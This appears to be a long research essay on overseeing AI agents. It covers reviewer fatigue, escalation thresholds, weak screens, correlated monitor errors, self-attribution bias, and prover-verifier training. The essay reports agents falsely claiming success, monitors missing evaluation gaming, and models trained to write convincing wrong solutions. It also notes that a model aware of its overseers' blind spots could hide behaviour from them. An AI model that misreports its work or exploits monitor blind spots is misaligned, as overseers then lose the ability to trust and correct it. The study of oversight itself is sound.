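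People also miss more targets when targets are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searching for rare targets were much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations, but were not reliably worse at telling targets from non-targets. Small studies reported the largest increases in reluctance, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, were affected about as much as novices.

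Part of this shift is sensible because the best threshold depends on the base rate as well as the stakes. The shift becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a dangerous command.

Inattention may contribute too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. This is hard to distinguish from reluctance to report a target, because someone who drifts off and answers "nothing there" by default also makes fewer detections and fewer false alarms.

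Telling people after every item whether they were right made them even more reluctant to report a target, perhaps because they learned from each "correct, nothing there" that targets are rare. Users who approve hundreds of harmless commands similarly learn that harmful ones are rare. Rewards can help, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity affected performance more than reward did.

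*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that have failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the display people had not yet looked at. The paper's own remedy resembles the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose. Students searched 250 displays of letters, 10% of which contained a target, mixed with 50 extra displays that all contained one. They found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

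When there were two kinds of target, the extra displays helped people find each kind in proportion to how often that kind appeared in them. Eye tracking suggested that people looked more at items resembling the planted targets rather than searching more thoroughly. If this carries over to oversight, planting obvious delete commands would train reviewers to notice delete commands but do little to help them catch a `git push` that leaks data. Most of this research uses letters or X-ray images, though, and reading an agent's actions may differ. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

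### When sending more to a reviewer makes things worse

If attention runs out, an automated guard that sends every action to a person may protect less than one that chooses. Turan explored this with a simulation in which a guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest. The reviewer's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of actions escalated so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

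Up to the capacity C, the reviewer never misses a dangerous action. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each extra review, to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 98% reliable on the 26th action, 50% reliable on the 50th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

The simulation used the 125 labelled actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. Dangerous actions get through when either the guard or the tired reviewer allows them.

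| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under Turan's penalties, escalating almost everything scores best if the reviewer never tires, because the guard judges these deliberately difficult cases poorly. When the reviewer does tire, moderate escalation scores better at all three capacities.

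This test had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and was the only person to label the actions. The result that full escalation is worse follows largely from the assumption that reliability falls with load. The simulated reviewer also appears to be better than real ones, since it catches everything when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan therefore treats the percentages as optimistic and claims only that the general pattern holds.

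The pattern also depends on the order of the queue. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, then by the formula 52% of them would get through at a capacity of 25 with full escalation. The simulation's 57% suggests that they tended to come late. If the reviewer handled the riskiest-looking actions first, escalating more could never hurt in this model, because each extra review would come after the more important ones. Auditors reviewing a day's finished work can use that order, but a person approving an agent's commands usually can't, because the agent is waiting for an answer to each one.

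Selective escalation may have a benefit that the simulation leaves out. Removing safe actions from the queue makes dangerous ones a larger share of what the reviewer sees, and the research on rare targets suggests that this would make reviewers more willing to report them.

### Using a weak screen to choose what to check

How much can a cheap, unreliable screen improve a small number of careful checks? Lei You answers this mathematically in *Epistemic Throughput* (2026). A screen gives a rough signal about each of K items, and the overseer then checks B of them thoroughly. The expected gain is about

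I_ver × B × (p + c √(JK/B))

I_ver is the information, in bits, gained from checking an item that turns out to matter. If the overseer is looking for dangerous outputs, the items that matter are the dangerous ones. The base rate p is the share of all items that matter, so checking B items at random would find B × p of them on average. J is the mutual information between the screen's signal and whether an item matters, in bits per item. K/B is the number of items screened for each one checked. The factor c depends on the screen and can't exceed √(ln 2 / 2), about 0.59.

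The expression in brackets is the hit rate, the share of checked items that matter. The overseer picks items using only the screen's signal, so by the data-processing inequality the choice contains at most J bits about whether an item matters. The overseer checks only a fraction B/K of the items, so the divergence between the hit rate and the base rate is at most JK/B bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the hit rate can therefore exceed the base rate by at most 0.59 × √(JK/B).

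If 1% of 10,000 outputs are dangerous and an overseer has time to check 100, checking at random would find one dangerous output on average. A monitor might score each output for suspicion with a d′ of 1, not much better than the 0.78 estimated for Anthropic's testers. Its scores would give about 0.007 bits per output, less than a tenth of the uncertainty about whether the output is dangerous. Checking the 100 highest-scoring outputs would still find 8.7 dangerous ones on average, almost nine times as many as random checking.

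This is still far below the formula's ceiling, which is a hit rate of about 51%. The ceiling holds for every possible screen, and most screens fall well short of it. For a very weak screen that ranks items by score, *Epistemic Throughput* gives the constant

c = √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × B/K) × m

Here m is how far above average the checked items score, in standard deviations. In the example, c is about 0.03. The B/K inside this square root cancels the K/B in the gain, so screening more items helps only by raising m. If scores follow a bell curve, m rises slowly, from 2.7 when the top 1% are checked to 3.4 when the top 0.1% are. It rises much faster if a few items score extremely high.

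Consider a screen that detects a single string, which appears in a tenth of dangerous outputs and never in safe ones. The screen cannot distinguish the other dangerous outputs from safe ones. Like the monitor, it carries about 0.007 bits per output. The table compares how many dangerous outputs reviewers would find in 100 checks using each.

| Outputs screened | Dangerous outputs among them | Found with bell-curve scores | Found with the tell-tale string |
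|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 16 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 26 | 100 |

With the string, a large enough pool gives the overseer 100 certain hits. With bell-curve scores, screening a million outputs instead of 10,000 only triples the number found. To use a few checks well, an overseer should therefore look for signals that are occasionally near-certain, even if they are uninformative about most outputs.

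A high hit rate can still leave most dangerous outputs unfound. Even with the string, 100 checks find only 1% of the dangerous outputs in a pool of a million. That may be enough for an auditor who wants examples of a fault, because one example can lead to a fix for many cases. It is little help to someone who must stop each dangerous action before it runs.

The formula also assumes that careful checks always reveal whether an item matters, that items are independent, and that nobody shapes outputs to fool the screen. If training or an adversary produces dangerous outputs that score as harmless, J shrinks, and could fall to zero for the outputs that matter most. In a simulation of 10,000 items, the results closely matched the theory's exact prediction for ranked checks, but the simulated scores followed the theory's own assumptions.

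### How much review do nearly equal agents need?

An AI agent's stated confidence can serve as a screen. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence, and a rule accepted confident verdicts and sent the rest to a human reviewer. If the rule accepts a share s of the cases, and the agent is right on a share a of those, the reliability of agent and reviewer together is

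R = s × a + (1 − s) × h

where h is the reviewers' success rate. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 0.9, and no clinician reviewed the cases.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the rules and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% on fresh cases, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to people and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, its confidence was higher for the right answer about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

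Both figures include a safety margin, because Chatrath and colleagues chose each rule to reach 81% on the first set of cases. If the rule had picked cases at random, both systems would have needed to send about 48% of them to people to reach that level. Compared with random selection, using GPT-5.4's confidence sent people about 9 fewer cases in every 100, and using Sonnet 5's sent them about 19 fewer.

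Comparing two systems at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen sent 62% of its cases to people and MiniMax sent 34%. Agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, so a review rule can only be adjusted in jumps, and the nearest rule available for Qwen went well past the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and no rule short of reviewing everything met the target.

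The assumed accuracy of reviewers matters as much as the screen. In this set-up, sending more cases to people who are right 90% of the time cannot raise reliability above 90%. GPT-5.4 would still meet its target if reviewers were right on 80.5% of the cases they received, and Sonnet 5 if they were right on 67.7%. The agents found those cases hardest, so reviewers may also find them harder than average. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate however many cases they receive. If they tire as the queue grows, GPT-5.4 is more likely to miss its target because its queue is longer, and it also needs more review.

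## Do more overseers correct each other's mistakes?

An engineer with an unreliable line can send a message several times and take a majority vote, as in MacKay's disk drive. An organisation can do the same with overseers by having several judge each output. Suppose three overseers each err on 10% of outputs, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

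P(majority wrong) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With five overseers, the figure is about 0.9%. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 generalizes this result. If voters on a yes/no question err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

The vote count is worth recording along with the verdict. When all three overseers agree, they are wrong only 0.14% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single overseer. The 27% of outputs that split the vote are the ones worth escalating.

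These results assume that overseers err independently. Suppose 5% of outputs fool every overseer, and each overseer errs independently on 5.3% of the rest. Each one still errs 10% of the time, but a majority vote of three is now wrong 5.8% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong 5.1% of the time, and adding more overseers can't bring the error rate below 5%. Agreement also no longer makes a verdict more likely to be right. A unanimous verdict from three overseers is wrong 5.8% of the time, slightly more often than a split one (5.3%), because the outputs that fool everyone never cause a split.

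### What people added to an automated check

Anthropic's study shows how far two real overseers overlap, because its automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the paid testers.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping a command whenever either overseer objected would have caught 943 of them. Adding the testers therefore raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

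Even if the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have added little, because they caught only 13.6% of commands overall. At that rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, for a combined detection rate of 90.5%. They actually refused 6, or 5.2%, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch. If the commands were all different, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but Anthropic does not say how many distinct commands it used.

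Even those six catches may have involved little judgement. A tester who refused prompts at the production rate of 3%, without reading them, would have stopped three or four of the 116.

Adding the testers would also block many safe commands. Among 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, the testers would stop about 0.6 dangerous commands that the check had missed. At a 3% false-alarm rate, they would refuse nearly 300 safe ones, or roughly 500 for each additional dangerous command stopped. Blocking a command only when both overseers object would reduce false alarms, but in the data it would have caught only 137 of the dangerous commands, or 13%.

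A better reviewer would catch more, and shared errors would then reduce detection by more. Yan's participants refused about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw. A reviewer who caught 60% of the 116 missed commands would bring combined detection to 95.6%. If the reviewer's rate on those commands fell in the same proportion as the testers' did, from 60% to about 23%, combined detection would be only 91.5%.

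### Blind spots

People and the check may have missed the same commands because some dangerous commands look like safe ones to both. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, develops a theory of such blind spots. Each overseer sorts all possible inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. If P(s) is what the overseer perceives of an input s, and g is whatever rule turns perceptions into verdicts, then

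P(s) = P(s′) implies g(P(s)) = g(P(s′))

Two inputs in the same class always get the same verdict. If one is a routine push and the other is a leak, the overseer will be wrong about one of them, whatever rule it uses.

A group of overseers can tell two inputs apart if at least one member can. So adding an overseer helps the group distinguish more inputs only if the new member can tell apart two inputs that all the existing members confuse.

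Suppose four code pushes differ in whether the destination is public and whether the files contain a password. Only the push that sends a password to a public destination is a leak. A monitor that reads only the command line can't tell the four apart, and neither can ten copies of it. A monitor that looks up the destination can separate public from private pushes, and one that scans the files can separate pushes with a password from those without. Neither can identify the leak by itself, but together they distinguish all four pushes. The rule for combining their verdicts also matters, because blocking a push when either monitor flags it would stop three of the four, while blocking it only when both flag it would stop just the leak.

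Anthropic's check improved more from new information than from adding the testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic dangerous actions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and what uncommitted work it holds. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This drop of five percentage points compares with 0.6 from adding the testers, although the two figures come from different sets of actions.

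If all the overseers confuse the same two inputs, they cannot discover this by comparing their observations, because the two inputs look the same to each of them. A model that knows which inputs its overseers confuse can, in principle, hide any difference between those inputs.

Mahran assumes that each output reaches the overseer unchanged and that the same input always produces the same verdict. The theory therefore covers what Shannon called distortion but not noise. Under these assumptions a second copy of a monitor is useless, whereas in the voting arithmetic a second copy with independent errors is as good as any other overseer. Real overseers make both kinds of mistake. A second reading can catch what a tired reviewer skipped, but it won't help if nobody checks where the push is going. The theory also treats two inputs as either distinguishable or not, so it can show whether an extra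 monitor could help but not by how much.

### How reliable are automated monitors?

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 responses. Half showed misbehaviour, such as insecure code, a correct answer abandoned because of a misleading cue, or a trick that satisfied the evaluation without doing the task. The benchmark paired each misbehaving response with a harmless one to the same kind of request, so it measured misses and false alarms equally well.

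Monitors missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), which suggests that part of the variation comes from where each model sets its threshold. But many models did worse than some other model on both rates, which a different threshold cannot explain. The models that balanced the two best were mostly proprietary. All the models tested are older than today's leading models, so the gaps between models and between kinds of misbehaviour are more informative than the absolute rates.

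When Yang and colleagues prompted monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer outright safety violations but raised many more false alarms on harmless responses. The requirement did little to help them detect reasoning distorted by a misleading cue, probably because the distortion is spread through the text and there is no single sentence to quote.

Training helped mainly with the kind of fault in the training data. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, missed 59% of insecure code before training on such examples and none afterwards, with 3% false alarms. But the trained monitor missed 86% of code that gamed its evaluation. After training on all 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of the gaming cases, up from 49% before any training. In Mahran's terms, training may have made the monitor better at one distinction while it lost or stopped using another.

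A monitor's accuracy also depends on whether it is judging its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code changes either in the conversation where they had written them or in a fresh one, where the code appeared to come from a user. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good change scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.99 in a fresh conversation and 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same reply that produced it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a change that followed a planted malicious instruction when the change appeared to be its own.

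This leniency was strongest when the model had just written the code itself, and much weaker or absent for code from elsewhere. Only telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. A fresh copy of the same model is therefore a better second overseer than the copy that wrote the code. Developers usually test monitors on fixed examples that something else wrote, so these tests can make a self-reviewing agent look more reliable than it is.

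Sometimes a much simpler tool catches more mistakes than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success when the state of the system shows that the task failed. AI judges were poor at spotting these false reports. Classifiers that only weigh how often words appear found four to eight times as many as the best judge for the same amount of human review. For high-stakes work, the paper recommends checking the agent's report against the state of the system, because the report alone can't establish whether the task succeeded.

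### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often combine AI judges from several companies in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. To measure how much independent evidence such a panel supplies, researchers use a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten independent judges. If ρ is 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number would count as 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

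In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

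The nine panel members all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one with independent errors, even when Kohli gave those methods the correct answers.

Stronger judges share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on the same 400 pairs of responses. The judges picked the better response in each pair.

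| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have reached about 98% accuracy by majority vote.

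The last row shows why the effective number is a poor guide to choosing a panel. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong judges rarely make the same mistakes. It also raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of three leading models was more accurate still, with an effective number of only 1.4. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, where the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the panel of three.

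Some of the shared error may come from the answer key. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, and if the panel's members share a reading that differs from the key, they will all be marked wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and general language models were confidently wrong in nearly all the same places. It lists shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them. Difficulty alone explains little, since Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions to items that people also found hard.

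A similar pattern appears in code, where correctness is easier to check. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. The programs often failed on the same inputs, even when their structure differed. Majority voting gained less than half of what it would have if the failures had been independent, and no group of models beat the best single one. Changing the model affected the overlap in failures most, and changing the prompt had almost no effect.

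A panel is weaker when its judges make the same mistakes, but it is worse for a judge to share mistakes with the model it checks, because the judge then misses those mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even when different companies had built them.

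A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked some of those models' correct answers as wrong.

The bias extends to similar models from other companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%, although Llama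 was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

These comparisons concern knowledge and reasoning, where the judge has to know the answer. A monitor looking for a deleted database doesn't need that kind of knowledge, so overseers' mistakes may overlap less there. They probably overlap just as much on hard technical work.

### When does adding a person help?

People's errors should overlap less with a model's than another model's do, but that alone does not make the combination better than the AI. Suppose that a person can accept or overrule the AI's answer to a yes/no question. Overruling pays only if

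(share of AI answers that are wrong) × (rate of overruling wrong answers) > (share that are right) × (rate of overruling right answers)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person will overrule more wrong answers than right ones only if they are more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

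The people in Palod's study who read the AI's full reasoning overruled 46% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. At those rates, on questions with two options, they would improve on the AI only if it were wrong more than 35% of the time. With more than two options the threshold is higher, because a person who overrules a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

Experimental results fit this arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments and found that combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. According to the paper's figures as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 standard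 deviations when the person was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The larger pool had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The experiments vary enormously, and most measured ordinary task performance, where a missed error and a false alarm are about equally bad. In oversight, a person who rarely improves accuracy may still be worth having if the few errors they catch are catastrophic and their false alarms do little harm. Anthropic's testers, with one extra catch for roughly 500 needless refusals, did not meet that standard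 under Turan's penalties.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that groups mixing physicians and language models diagnosed written medical cases better than either kind alone. The study used 40,762 physician diagnoses of 2,133 cases and gave the same cases to five models. An individual physician named the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of those where a model had left it off its list. The physicians' errors therefore overlapped with the models', but far less than the testers' errors overlapped with those of Anthropic's check.

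How the answers were combined probably mattered too. In that study, a formula merged lists that physicians and models had made separately, and gave more weight to sources with a better record. Physicians never saw or overruled a model's answer, and a persuasive wrong answer from one source could not influence another. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and missed the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, which left many mistakes that physicians' answers could correct. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and physicians may also make the ones that remain.

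People who work with an AI's answer in front of them seem to need to learn when the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 result. Studies that gave people both explanations and feedback on whether each decision had been right tended to find that people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. Studies that gave explanations without feedback tended to find the reverse. The comparison is between studies, so other differences could be responsible. Planted errors of the kind Yin and colleagues propose would supply such feedback in ordinary oversight work.

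Combinations of people and AI also did better in the 2026 data when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this too is only an association. For a coding agent, it would be sensible to run the automated check on every command and have the developer answer the questions that only a developer can. For example, a lookup can show that a repository is public, but the developer would know whether the team meant to publish that code.

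## Can a model be trained to write what a weaker checker can verify?

If an output is hard to check, adding overseers gives the same hard text to more readers. Developers can also change the sender, which is the model. The engineer in MacKay's disk-drive example designs the encoder and decoder together. A developer can't redesign a human reviewer but can train a model to write for a checker with known limits, such as one who is less capable than the model and has under a minute to read.

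Training a model only to be right can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to school-level word problems. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors reliably told right solutions from wrong ones before this training, but afterwards they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

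### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tested a remedy adapted from a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads each problem and solution and scores how likely the solution is to be right. Before each problem, the same prover is told either to be helpful and solve it, or to be "sneaky" and write a wrong solution that looks right.

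Solutions are checkable when two conditions hold. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, which keeps false alarms low. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, which requires a high detection rate against a sender trying to get past the check. The detection rates in earlier sections mostly describe mistakes or planted commands that nobody had tuned to fool the particular reviewer.

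Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier trains on solutions labelled right or wrong, in equal numbers, from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it by reinforcement learning, on a different set of problems. The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the assigned role.
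3. The new prover's solutions, including its successful deceptions, join the verifier's training data. Both models go back to their original weights, and the next round begins.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the prover can be any function and the verifier commits to its strategy first, an equilibrium of this game exists exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold. Real networks are more limited and training may never reach an equilibrium, so the theorem motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that training will achieve completeness and soundness.

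The details of the prover's reward matter. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem, with its own included. The reward is

V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
−V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
−1 if V′ is zero or below

A helpful prover gets a reward of −1 for a correct but obscure solution with a below-average score, and −0.5 for a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average. A clear but wrong solution can therefore get a higher reward than a correct but obscure one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because one that put correctness first gave worse results in training. They suspect that under the other reward the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier recognise the style instead of checking the solution. Under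 the reward they chose, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last.

Success also depends on the verifier's size relative to the prover. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, possibly because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

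To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive the verifiers. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

The training was meant to produce text that people could check, but no people took part in it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore asked 75 contractors to judge solutions as right or wrong, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether they had judged correctly. The researchers left out about a third of the problems, those on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong.

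Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly with each round. By the end, they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, though the prover solved substantially more problems. The game therefore let the model improve without the loss of legibility that ordinary training had caused. A small model had stood in for the human reader throughout, so this is good evidence that legibility can carry over from one weak reader to another, at least for school mathematics.

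Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, even as the verifiers became harder to fool. An early wrong solution rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A late one calculates the cost of painting an apartment in orderly steps, but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the job takes four gallons of paint instead of three. The contractors' decline was measured in a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness may explain some of it. If the result holds, the training produces a model that writes clearer correct solutions and, when instructed, more convincing wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the wrong ones to train models that criticise other models' work.

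The method also needs problems with known answers, since the verifier learns from labels. Oversight is hardest on problems without such labels, and Kirchner and colleagues can only hope that legibility learned on labeled problems extends to them.

### The legibility tax

The prover trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

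Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much the reader gains from being able to check. Suppose a reader can't follow the 80% model's solutions and accepts all of them. Out of 1,000 answers, the reader uses 800 right ones and 200 wrong ones. If the same reader accepts 90% of the legible 60% model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the reader uses 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones. That is 120 fewer wrong answers, but also 260 fewer right ones. At the same acceptance rates, a model that was both legible and 80% accurate would give the reader 720 right answers and 40 wrong ones.

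Kirchner and colleagues thought that part of the tax came from their own set-up, in which the prover worked out the answer and explained it in the same text, so any demand on the explanation was also a demand on the reasoning. Kim and Lee separate the two jobs. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, keeping the solver's final answer. The verifier now plays the game against the translator, which again has two roles. The faithful translator argues for the solver's answer and the sneaky one argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee tell the sneaky translator the right answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

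The solver and translator were both Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The accuracies below are for 1,024 test problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it preserved nearly all of the solver's accuracy. This is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the translator's training rewarded it for keeping the answer. The 35-point gap to the ordinary game probably overstates the accuracy lost to legibility training. Kim and Lee's version of that game had the prover write its proof without reasoning first, which they name as another possible cause of its poor score.

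There is little evidence on whether the translations are easier to check, which is what matters for oversight. The translations became shorter and more structured from round to round, and in the second round the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong arguments. Kim and Lee did not run an experiment with people and left that to future work.

They also use "faithful" much more narrowly than chain-of-thought research does. It means only that the translation ends in the solver's answer. The steps may have nothing to do with how the solver got there, and if the solver is wrong, the translator still has to produce an argument for the wrong answer.

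### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Prover-verifier games reward a model for solutions that a reader can check, but an overseer may also want the reasoning to reveal what the model is about to do. Anwar and colleagues propose training for this without labels, by rewarding the model for I(O;Z|X), the information that its reasoning Z carries about its output O given the prompt X. The reasoning can't reveal more than this amount about any property of the output.

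To estimate this quantity, they have the model make 16 attempts at each prompt. For an attempt with reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, the estimate is

Îᵢ = ln π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − ln [ (1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x) ]

where π is the probability that the model gives to an output. The formula compares how likely this output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all 16 attempts.

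Suppose that the only possible outputs are an honest program and a cheating one, and that the model cheats in 8 of the 16 attempts. If all 16 chains of thought read alike, each output has a probability of 0.5 whichever chain comes before it, and the estimate is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. If each chain instead makes clear which program will follow, an output has a probability of 1 after the eight chains of its own kind and 0 after the others. The average is then 0.5, and the estimate is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats, or one bit. Cheating and honest attempts receive the same reward, because it depends only on openness.

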